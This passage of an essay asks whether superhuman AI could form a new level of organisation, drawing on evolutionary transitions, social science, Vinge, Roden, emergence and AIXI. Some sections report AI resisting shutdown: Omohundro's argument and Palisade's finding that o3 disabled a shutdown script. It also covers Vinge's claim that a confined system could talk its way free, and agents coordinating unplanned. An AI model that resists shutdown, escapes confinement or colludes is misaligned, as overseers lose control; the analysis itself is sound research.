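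Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems, at least to some degree, to produce models that can reason with human abstractions. However, fluent writing is weak evidence of how a model thinks, because a model has to use human concepts in its writing to continue human text, whether or not it reasons with them.

### What would a change of kind look like in data?

Researchers disagree about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow, which bears on this question. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones did much better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

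Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last improvement in accuracy, from 0.9 to 0.99, is much smaller than the one before it, but it adds more to the success rate. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual.

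The models in that dispute are long out of date, and Genewein and colleagues conclude only that at least some of the jumps may have been artefacts of scoring. A jump can still matter, because someone who needs the whole answer to be right has little use for a model with an accuracy of 0.5. But the dispute was about whether abilities appear suddenly, and a sudden change need not be a change of kind. In the ten-step task, the success rate rises sharply although the model is only doing the same steps more reliably. A change of kind can also be gradual, since life probably developed from chemistry in many small stages, and biologists still need terms that chemists do not.

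Newer measurements of overall progress look fairly smooth. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, which gives each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It found that progress became about 90% faster after April 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis, also from September 2026, puts the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

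A steady rise in the index does not show that the newer models are the same kind of thing as the older ones, only better. The method assigns one number to any system that takes the tests, however the system works inside. A child who stops counting on her fingers and learns to carry digits is doing arithmetic in a new way, but her marks over the year may rise steadily. People also choose the tests, so an ability that nobody has thought of testing might not affect the index. A sudden jump in the index would not show a difference in kind either, for the same reason as in the ten-step task.

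Forecasts of what systems do would be better evidence. Researchers could tell forecasters what a system knows and what it is trying to achieve, ask them to predict its choices, and repeat this with increasingly capable systems. If the forecasts stayed about as good, that would suggest a difference in degree. Worse forecasts would not by themselves show a difference in kind, because the system might only be harder to follow, as a grandmaster is for a beginner.

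The case for a difference in kind would be much stronger if adding some variable that psychologists don't need made the forecasts accurate again. One candidate is how recently a copy of the AI pooled what it had learned with other copies. But that variable describes the copy's relations with others, so if it did improve the forecasts, it might be evidence of a new level in the group rather than in the single mind.

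## Could many AI systems, or people and AI together, form a new level?

A group of minds is above the psychological level in the strict sense, because minds are its parts, but not every group is a level of organisation. There is little to say about the passengers on a bus, for example, beyond what we would say about each one. Biologists have worked out what happens when separate organisms become a single larger one, and social scientists study groups whose members stay separate. They give rather different answers about what a collection of AI systems, or of people and AI systems, might become.

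### How many organisms become one

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a handful of events that changed how living things are organised, such as the origins of chromosomes, complex cells and insect colonies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts eight, or perhaps only seven, in nearly four billion years. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) points out that the term "major transition" covers two processes, which often occur together. One is the appearance of a new way of passing on information, such as language. The other, and the only one that builds a new whole out of old ones, is an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that natural selection acts on as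 a whole.

*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) reports that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the transitions on this list could easily not have happened and that there may be no more of them. The list therefore does not imply that AI will be the next transition.

A new individual of this kind has three features. First, such individuals differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and their offspring resemble them. Second, their parts no longer reproduce separately. Third, the parts usually do different jobs. A honeybee colony has all three. Some colonies thrive and found new ones, which resemble them because the bees descend from the same queen. Workers rarely have offspring of their own, and they gather food and defend the hive while the queen lays eggs. If parts start reproducing for themselves again, they can ruin the whole, as happens in cancer.

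In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) asks how a group could ever start to reproduce. Natural selection would normally explain something so complicated, but it can't act on groups until they have offspring. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can make groups reproduce at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. For example, cells in a pond might need oxygen from the surface and be able to stay there only by clinging to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new one on the empty reed. The mats vary, leave offspring and resemble their parents simply because the reeds stand apart, even though the cells have not evolved to be parts of anything.

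Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and used each to start two new wells with about 100 cells apiece. Yellow communities survived under this selection. When the experimenters instead chose wells at random, every well had turned green after 35 rounds, because green cells grow faster.

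Selection between groups can therefore overcome selection within them. But no new individual had formed, because the experimenters did all the selecting and the two strains had no way of keeping themselves in balance. Rainey expects mechanisms for keeping that balance to evolve. In computer models they do, and the groups then keep resembling their parents after the modeller stops selecting them.

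### From the mitochondrion to the personal AI

Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. The pair gave rise to all animals, plants and fungi. Cells with better mitochondria leave more descendants, and they pass their mitochondria on when they divide. A mitochondrion cannot reproduce outside a cell, because it has lost most of its genes. Human mitochondria keep 37, while the nucleus holds the genes for more than a thousand of the proteins they need. The nucleus and mitochondria also divide the work, with the nucleus handling information and the mitochondria producing energy.

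In people, only mothers pass on mitochondria. Rainey thinks that if both parents did, different lines of mitochondria would probably come into conflict and harmful mutations could spread.

Rainey argues that a person and an AI system could make the same transition with surprisingly little intervention. Suppose a law required everyone to carry a personal AI, and required parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Each child would then inherit an AI adapted to the parents, as well as their genes. If some combinations of person and AI raised more children than others, natural selection would act on the combination. He expects the two partners to grow more dependent on each other until the law is no longer necessary.

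| Mark of a new individual | Cell and mitochondrion | Person and AI system today | Person and AI under Rainey's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholes vary and pass on their differences | Yes | Barely, since millions of people share one model and children choose their own | Yes, if what parents copy still matters when the child uses it |
| Parts no longer reproduce separately | Yes, and almost no complex cell can live without mitochondria | No, since people have children without AI and companies copy AI without regard to who has children | The AI's copying follows human reproduction, but people could still have children without it |
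| Parts do different jobs | Yes | To some extent, as when a phone remembers and navigates for its owner | Increasingly, if dependence grows |

The weak point is inheritance. Rainey himself says that people and the microbes living in them would evolve as one unit if babies got microbes only from their mothers and acquired none later. By the same standard, a child's AI would have to come from her parents and then change little under outside influence. But companies replace their models every few months, while a human generation lasts 25 or 30 years. By the time the child grew up, perhaps only a file of her parents' preferences would be left. Ten generations of selection would take at least 250 years, and it is hard to believe that any of the original software would survive that long.

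Someone might object that people also hand down hammers, and that hammers affect who prospers and evolve in design. Rainey accepts the comparison but replies that a hammer can't learn from its owner or respond to her. That difference makes AI a better candidate for a close partnership, but it also makes the inheritance problem worse, because a system that learns quickly will not stay as the parents left it.

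### One AI for everybody

In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg proposed a looser arrangement. Their essay, whose opening is reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), imagines an AI system embedded across the world's institutions. It does not copy itself, but it advises people, mediates between them, learns from them and probably modifies its own code. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) explains that people could provide reproduction and energy while the AI serves as the information centre. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) more bluntly describes humans as subcomponents of something that an AI coordinates.

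Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partner, career and education, and in their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. Hochberg adds that such a transformation need not be threatening, since in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable organisms. People may not find this reassuring if they are the parts that would lose autonomy.

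However, selection requires several wholes, and there would be only one if a single system served everybody. Bownds suggests that different cultures might combine with different AI systems and compete. This would provide variety among the wholes, but it would not mean that they produce offspring.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) largely concedes the point. An AI system that persists without reproducing can change which people do well, but the combination of people and AI has no descendants. He thinks a new individual could arise in two ways. AI systems might form lineages and then become bound to people, as the ancestors of mitochondria became bound to their hosts. Or people might pass AI systems on to their children as part of how a child develops, as in his imagined law. He calls a transition "autogenic" when the new part comes from within the lineage it joins.

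Transmissible cancers show that a new lineage can begin inside an organism. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, the cells of one animal's tumour have become a population that spreads from host to host and evolves on its own. These lineages became parasites rather than parts of a larger individual, so they are only a partial precedent for a new level of organisation. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* presents Rainey's paper as a way to clarify how people could recognise such a transition.

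Rainey's most realistic example is a business. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring. Suppose an AI system held all of a firm's routines, records, training and decisions. Someone could copy the system, recruit new people to work with it and have a second firm much like the first. Competition would then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep employees who complied with the system. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also suggests that organisations of this kind might make the transition to a new level.

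AI could help firms copy themselves faster and more exactly, and this could happen much sooner than a change that depends on human generations. Fast-food chains already open near-identical restaurants using a manual and a training course, and in 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes. But employees would still have children who did not belong to the firm, so they would be its members rather than the equivalent of cells in a body.

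Rainey also warns that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in charge. Selection on the combined system does not depend on where its parts came from, so people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. That is a real possibility if the combined system reproduces. People can also become subordinate to an organisation that never reproduces, as conscripts do in an army.

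### Has human society already become an individual?

Human societies had specialised parts long before AI. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, traces societies over 12,000 years using three measures he had already applied to animals and insect colonies: the number of members, the number of different jobs, and whether members can leave the group and survive.

Carmel proposes that human society is undergoing a transition in individuality. Societies have become much larger, more specialised and harder to leave. Hunter-gatherers lived in tribes of hundreds of people, while the Mesopotamian city of Uruk had about 40,000 at its peak. Persia passed ten million people about 2,500 years ago, and China passed a billion by 1982. Hunter-gatherer tribes had perhaps two to four distinct roles, the first city-states had more than ten professions, and a current American list has 5,412 occupations.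 Leaving had become nearly impossible by the time of the first cities, because no small group still had all the skills it needed.

His measures do not include reproduction, though, which is where the comparison with a beehive fails. Unlike hives, societies do not produce daughter societies that resemble them. Rainey grants that one society may expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. Carmel and colleagues introduced a collection of papers on the question and ended it with the biologist Daniel McShea's argument that no human transition has happened, is under way or is likely soon.

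A society can be a level of organisation without being an evolutionary individual. Markets, for example, don't reproduce, but economists can still state regularities about them. A transition to a new kind of evolutionary individual that included AI would be good evidence for a new level, since biologists could describe how these individuals vary and spread, but the absence of such a transition would be only weak evidence against one.

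A new evolutionary individual would not necessarily have a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, makes this point about people and AI, and proposes five degrees of closeness between them. At the loosest, the AI is a tool that its user could give up without thinking differently. Further along, the two have stable routines in which each responds to the other. At the closest, they jointly keep and revise a single record of events, and use it for memory, planning and judgement. Shi considers this closest degree not established. A driver who can't find her way without a navigation system has not reached it, because she and the system do not share a memory of the journey.

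### AI systems that evolve on their own

A new whole could also be made up entirely of machines. In an April 2026 PNAS paper, the biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Szathmáry, who helped draw up the original list of transitions, warned that AI may soon start to evolve. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* gives their definition of evolvable AI: systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

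*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, discusses two examples of evolving software. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming problems. Agents that score well are more likely to be picked for further modification. Boudry classes this as breeding because people chose the problems. In Tierra, an experiment from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of those parasites.

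AI systems might evolve much faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, explains that they could inherit what their predecessors had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Müller and his co-authors therefore want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control. Szathmáry warns that otherwise a new major transition could occur, in which AI replaces or at least dominates people.

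Boudry replied in PNAS that July with a shorter version of his argument. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich had compared today's AI systems to domestic animals. They argued that developers, customers and regulators select for helpfulness and obedience, so there is no reason to expect the selfishness that blind natural selection produces. But they accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

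Müller and his co-authors had two main objections to the comparison. First, farmers breed cattle for milk, which doesn't affect who is in control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that gives people control. Second, when anyone can download and modify a model, selection by thousands of users looks more like an ecosystem than a farm.

Boudry answers the second objection well by pointing out that the many kinds of dog were still produced by breeders, even though thousands of them worked independently. He answers the first by arguing that chess computers have become far stronger than people without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent that writes and runs code can act on the computers around it.

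In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this principle ignores the benefits people lose when a technology is held back, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They still disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) sensibly ask for measurements that would show when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls, since the line between breeder and ecosystem is hard to enforce without them.

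However the dispute ends, it has less to do with levels than the phrase "major transition" suggests. If self-copying AI systems displaced people, one kind of individual would have replaced another, as when grey squirrels displaced red ones. An ecosystem of such systems would have its own regularities, including arms races between parasites and hosts, but ecologists already study regularities of that kind. A transition in individuality would require AI systems that once copied themselves separately to become parts of something that copied itself as a whole. The scenario better fits the other sense of "major transition", which is a new way of passing on information.

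### AI as a medium and AI as a member

Social scientists do not require a group to have offspring, so they can ask more directly what AI adds to the group. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. They argue that we should not think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, condenses what millions of buyers and sellers want and know into one number, and a language model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing into a form people can consult.

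On this account, the whole is human society, and AI is one of the ways its members are connected. Print changed societies profoundly, but historians did not conclude that it had given Europe a level of organisation above the social. The comparison with print and market prices fits a model that answers questions better than it fits an agent that works on a task for days and negotiates with other agents, which neither print nor prices can do.

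In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence has always been social. They reject the picture of superintelligence as a single godlike mind, and expect the next great increase in intelligence to come from large mixed populations of people and AI agents, organised more like a city than a brain. They want these populations to have institutions with checks and balances, as courts and markets do, so that safety does not depend only on training each system to behave well.

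If they are right, greatly superhuman intelligence would belong to the social level, which already exists. The proposal to govern AI agents through institutions relies on what people already know about institutions, so it depends on AI societies being like ours.

### Societies of thought

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), an experimental study led by Junsol Kim. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kim and colleagues collected this working for 8,262 problems and used another language model to look for signs of conversation in it, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and disagreements that were later reconciled. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B showed far more of these signs than ordinary models did.

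To find out whether this helped, the researchers identified a feature inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that is associated with expressions of surprise in conversation. When they strengthened it during an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In a separate experiment, they rewarded small models for solving the puzzle, and conversational habits increased even though they didn't reward those directly. A model first trained on dialogues also learned faster than one first trained on monologues, reaching about 38% accuracy after 40 training steps, compared with 28%.

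These experiments are good evidence that arguing with itself can help a model to reason, but much weaker evidence that the voices in the argument form a society. A person who argues with themselves is still one person, and here too a single network writes every voice. None of the voices exists before or after the exchange, and another language model marked where one perspective ended and the next began.

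Even if the voices were separate agents, they would be parts of one reasoner, so they would lie beneath its beliefs and goals rather than form a level above the psychological. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed a similar explanation of human psychology, in which the mind is built from many simple agents that are not minds themselves.

### Two million agents and one good one

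A population of separate AI agents is a better candidate for a new level. *Superminds Test* (April 2026) examined Moltbook, a social network with more than two million AI agents as users. The researchers introduced agents of their own to test whether the population could reason together about hard problems, combine information held by different agents, and manage simple interactions. The population did no better on the hard problems than a single leading model. The agents seldom combined the information they held, and they often failed at trivial coordination. Conversations rarely went beyond one reply, and many replies were generic or off topic.

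This shows that having many agents is not enough by itself, but it is weak evidence of what AI agents could do with a common task and a reason to cooperate. Two million strangers on a human social network might not do well on the same test either. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had coordinated with one another during testing, though nobody had planned for them to.

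A crowd of AI systems may also disappoint for a mathematical reason. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how voting can make a group more reliable than its members. If each voter is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if all the voters make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, however large the group. Copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, so adding copies helps less than adding people with different backgrounds. A group of copies can still gain by dividing up a long job.

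Condorcet's result is a regularity about groups, but we can derive it from the voters' accuracy and how far their errors coincide. A group property that the members' abilities did not determine would be more interesting. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for one by giving 192 small groups of people a variety of tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The members' average intelligence predicted this general ability only weakly, and groups in which a few people did most of the talking performed worse. Other psychologists have since argued that individual intelligence explains much more of it. Psychologists first looked for this kind of factor in groups of people, but finding a stable one in teams of AI agents would support a level above the single system.

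### New members or a new level?

Most organisation among AI systems, or between people and AI, is familiar social organisation with new members. Economics would still apply to a firm that replaced its buyers with AI agents. If the price of copper rose, the agents would look for cheaper suppliers, as the human buyers did, and an economist could predict this without knowing whether people or AI agents were buying. The regularity depends on the members' goals and what they can exchange, so it still holds when the members change.

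Digital minds can be copied and reset, which would change some social regularities. A firm that has trained one AI agent can have 10,000 copies the same day, so a shortage of skilled workers need not last as long as it takes to train more. People often keep promises because others will remember if they don't, but if an owner can reset an agent's memory, its partners have to judge the owner's reputation instead of the agent's. An election would be worthless if candidates could gain votes by copying their supporters. These changes are strange by human standards, but we can describe them with ordinary social concepts such as training, reputation and votes.

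Those concepts could fail if the members stopped being distinct. Suppose thousands of copies of an AI pool what they learn every few seconds, and engineers constantly create, merge and delete them. Social science would then have no stable individuals to study, because none would last to hold jobs, keep promises or cast votes. Psychology might not fit either if different copies were pursuing incompatible plans at the same time.

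A system like that would also come close to fitting biology's account of an individual. Rival companies' systems would vary, each new version would inherit much from the last, and no copy would reproduce except when the company copied it. The copies would differ from mitochondria mainly in never having lived independently. They would be more like the cells of an animal, which all descend from one egg. People would still be doing the breeding, and the system might just be one mind with many bodies. But if it had stable regularities that neither the copies' beliefs nor their interactions could explain, it would be a much better candidate for a new level than any group researchers have studied so far.

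## What can be known about a new level before it appears?

Nobody has built a greatly superhuman system whose copies constantly merge and divide, so we can't look for its regularities. People preparing for one have to rely on what they can work out beforehand, and some writers think they can work out almost nothing.

### Vinge's wall across the future

The best-known pessimist is Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that animals mostly solve new problems at the speed of natural selection, while people solve many of them thousands of times faster by imagining the results of different actions. Machines that ran such imaginary trials much faster than we do would speed up progress again, including progress in building still more intelligent machines. Vinge called this the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he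 would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought science-fiction writers had already run into this problem. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. However, most useful forecasts need much less detail than a novelist, who has to know what the characters think and say. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing whose. Vinge himself predicted that strongly superhuman beings would communicate far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge pieces of themselves. More than thirty years later, Genewein and colleagues list much the same abilities among the advantages of digital minds.

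Vinge weakened his claim five years later in an email debate, *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He now said only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this amounted to saying that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Hal Finney, a programmer, challenged the popular comparison that we would understand posthumans no better than insects understand us. He pointed out that insects predict people quite well for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid us as they avoid other large animals, and cockroaches thrive in our kitchens.

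Finney's reply is a good one, but those insects come from lineages that had long lived alongside large animals or people. The dodo shows that a model of the world that worked before something new arrived can fail badly afterwards. It had evolved on an island without people, showed little fear of the sailors who landed there, and was extinct within about a century.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

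In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) makes a more careful argument, which doesn't depend on superior intelligence. He begins by observing that people and their technology depend on each other. Financial markets stop without people, and people can't do long division without a system of numerals. He calls the whole network of people, tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals the Wide Human. It includes anything, even a toothbrush, that depends on the network to keep working and contributes something in return.

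A thing leaves the Wide Human when technical change allows it to function and reproduce outside the network. Roden defines a posthuman as anything that has left, or that descends from something that has. Descent includes manufacture, so if people build an AI system and it builds another, both are our descendants. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) adds that only agents qualify, since otherwise a phone would become posthuman when thrown away.

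Today's AI systems have not disconnected, because people still have to maintain and power the machines they run on. A system could far exceed us in intelligence and remain part of the Wide Human, while a swarm of unintelligent robots that mined metal and built their own replacements would have left it. Disconnection is therefore not the same as a new level of organisation. Markets, for example, have regularities of their own but have always depended on people.

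Roden thinks we can know almost nothing about posthumans in advance. Many technologies might lead to disconnection, and they may have little else in common, so we can't infer from the definition what posthumans would be like. Only a working model would prove that such a technology is feasible, and by the time someone has one, disconnection may be about to begin. He therefore expects disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys for something we can't infer from the initial state of a process and can discover only by letting the process run. After it had happened once, people could predict further cases of the same type.

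This leads to what Roden calls the posthuman impasse. Our technology might produce posthumans, so we ought to judge whether that would be good or bad, but we can't judge lives that we can't foresee. Roden's solution is to create the conditions in which we could judge them, so he concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman where this would help us understand them.

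*Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) discusses two scholars who reject the idea of a break between humans and posthumans, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles and the philosopher Andy Clark. Both hold that our tools have always been part of what we are. Clark concludes that wiring people to gadgets would continue what humans have long done, and that we should stop believing in a posthuman future. Roden accepts much of their account of people but argues that a system with such changeable parts could also turn into something no longer human. That seems right, since having made writing and clocks part of ourselves does not guarantee that we will do the same with everything we make.

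Roden considers an objection from the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do something that might be disastrous. He replies that the strictest version would forbid almost any decision about technology, including a decision to give up a technology. A milder version requires some evidence of danger, and he thinks there will be none until disconnection is close. But this is a reason to watch the technology closely as it develops, not to go through with disconnection in order to learn what happens.

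The judgement might also come too late. Posthumans by definition no longer need us, so people who decided that disconnection had been a mistake might have no way to reverse it. If we became posthuman ourselves, the people making the judgement would have changed too. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul compares such choices with deciding whether to become a vampire when all your friends who have done it recommend it. Roden concedes in his 2018 paper that we can't deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the deliberation. He also concedes that his thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred, so someone who took his advice might not know whether the experiment had worked.

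But his argument is weakest where he moves from claiming that nobody could derive a disconnection without letting it happen to claiming that nobody could foresee anything morally important about it. He cites the philosopher Mark Bedau on emergence, but Bedau's account supports only the first claim.

### Why emergence limits prediction without ending it

A weakly emergent state is one we can derive only by simulation. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the example of the R pentomino, a pattern of five squares in the Game of Life. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It keeps changing for 1,103 steps, then settles into a stable arrangement that fits into a region of 51 by 109 squares, apart from a few gliders that travel away. A faster calculator would reach this result sooner, but it would still have to work through the steps.

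Even so, someone who had never run the R pentomino could have worked out a limit on how far it would spread. A square turns on only if exactly three of its neighbours are on, so a pattern can spread by at most one square per step in any direction. The R pentomino starts in a block three squares wide, so after 1,103 steps everything it has produced must lie within a block 2,209 squares wide. This limit is certain, but it is very loose.

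People can also learn what a pattern is likely to do by running other patterns. Bedau describes starting from many random grids and counting how often a glider soon appears. This gives the probability that a glider will soon appear in the next random grid, before anyone has run it. For AI, the equivalent would be to test many smaller or earlier systems and look for trends.

Bedau's definition doesn't require a weakly emergent state to follow any simple pattern, so even randomness at the broad level would count as emergent. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* revises the definition to require that the system's broad states be compressible, meaning that we can describe them more briefly than by listing every detail. A level of organisation needs regularities, so it would have to meet this stricter condition, and investigators would have patterns to find.

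Simulating an AI raises a special difficulty, because an exact simulation of a program is the program itself. We could find out what a superhuman system would do by running it in confinement, if the confinement held, but Vinge thought it would not. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than their captors could surely, over a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. If he might be right, whatever we can learn without running the system is valuable.

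### What physics rules out

Any system has to obey the laws of physics, however it is organised. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Signals can't travel faster than light. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Other laws limit how fast a given mass can compute and how much information can fit into a region with a given energy.

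These limits sometimes allow firm predictions. A common type of encryption has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷. If an ordinary computer at room temperature tried them all and erased one bit for each, it would use more than 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun would need about 3 × 10²² years to give off that much energy, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. No superintelligence will read an encrypted message this way. But the calculation rules out only this method, and a superintelligence might instead use a quantum computer, which would need far fewer steps, find a flaw in the cipher, or trick the owner into revealing the key.

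Genewein and colleagues similarly conclude that the known limits don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could achieve larger goals, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. Results from the theory of computation are no more decisive, because many of them concern the hardest cases of a problem, and approximate methods often work well on the cases people care about.

Even at the speed of light, a signal needs at least 0.04 seconds to get from one side of the Earth to the other. A processor running at three billion cycles a second completes more than 120 million cycles in that time. A system spread across the planet would therefore combine very fast local activity with much slower communication between regions. Chemists can describe molecules simply in part because nuclei move much more slowly than electrons. A similar gap in speed might make a simple higher-level description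 of the system possible, but it wouldn't guarantee one, because a slow message can still carry any amount of detail.

### The best possible agent

AIXI, the agent at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, is an upper limit of another kind. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight, as the Legg–Hutter score does with environments. It adjusts these weights as evidence comes in and drops any program that an observation rules out. Before each action, AIXI finds the plan with the highest weighted average reward across the remaining programs and takes that plan's first step. It needs no added curiosity, because this rule already makes it explore whenever it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up.

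The theory assumes that the world is computable and that simpler worlds are more likely before there is any evidence. Someone must also decide what earns a reward and how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. On these assumptions, no agent gets more reward than AIXI on average across all computable worlds, though a specialist may beat it in a particular one. The method AIXI uses for prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average. Leike and Hutter's objection about the choice of programming language still applies, because that choice affects which worlds count as simple.

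Nobody can build AIXI. Some programs never finish, and there is no general method for identifying them, so no computer could work out the exact weights. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but the crudest need vastly more of it for each modest gain. AIXI also can't represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and a world that contained AIXI would not be computable. Genewein and colleagues report a recent extension of the theory that addresses both problems.

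This upper bound is mainly useful for checking exaggerated claims about superintelligence. Broad's archangel began with complete knowledge of the atoms, but any real system would have to learn about the world from evidence. AIXI shows that even perfect reasoning can't extract more information than the evidence contains, so a superintelligence would still predict fair coin tosses correctly only half the time.

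AIXI, the most capable agent in Marcus Hutter's theory, is defined by expectations about the world and a goal. A psychologist could describe such an agent in familiar terms, at least in outline, so greater ability need not take a system beyond the psychological level. But this follows from how Hutter defined AIXI, and engineers may build real systems quite differently.

### Goals that serve other goals

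A system's goals may be easier to foresee than its thoughts. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a robot designed only to play chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that surviving, keeping the same goals, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources would usually help an agent get what it ultimately wants, whatever that is. If so, we could predict some of what a superintelligence would seek without knowing its ultimate goals.

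Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose, for example, that a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to rank highest under the system's goals, staying on has a 90% chance of being its best option.

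However, engineers don't choose goals at random. If they succeed in training a system to prefer being switched off whenever someone asks, the number of alternatives makes no difference. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that even randomly selected desires support only part of Bostrom's list. An agent with such desires is more likely to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or keep more options open later. He found no such bias towards the other items, including acquiring resources.

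Experiments have not settled the dispute either. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated and found that the behaviour stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. This suggests confusion about conflicting orders more than a drive to survive, though either could interfere with an urgent shutdown.

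We can be fairly confident that a system with long-term plans usually has some reason to keep itself running. How strong that reason is compared with the system's other goals depends on its training, and we can't infer it from the system's intelligence.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Chess ratings show how confidently a weak player can expect to lose to a strong one. A win scores 1 and a draw scores ½, and a player who is rated D points above her opponent has an expected score per game of

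E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

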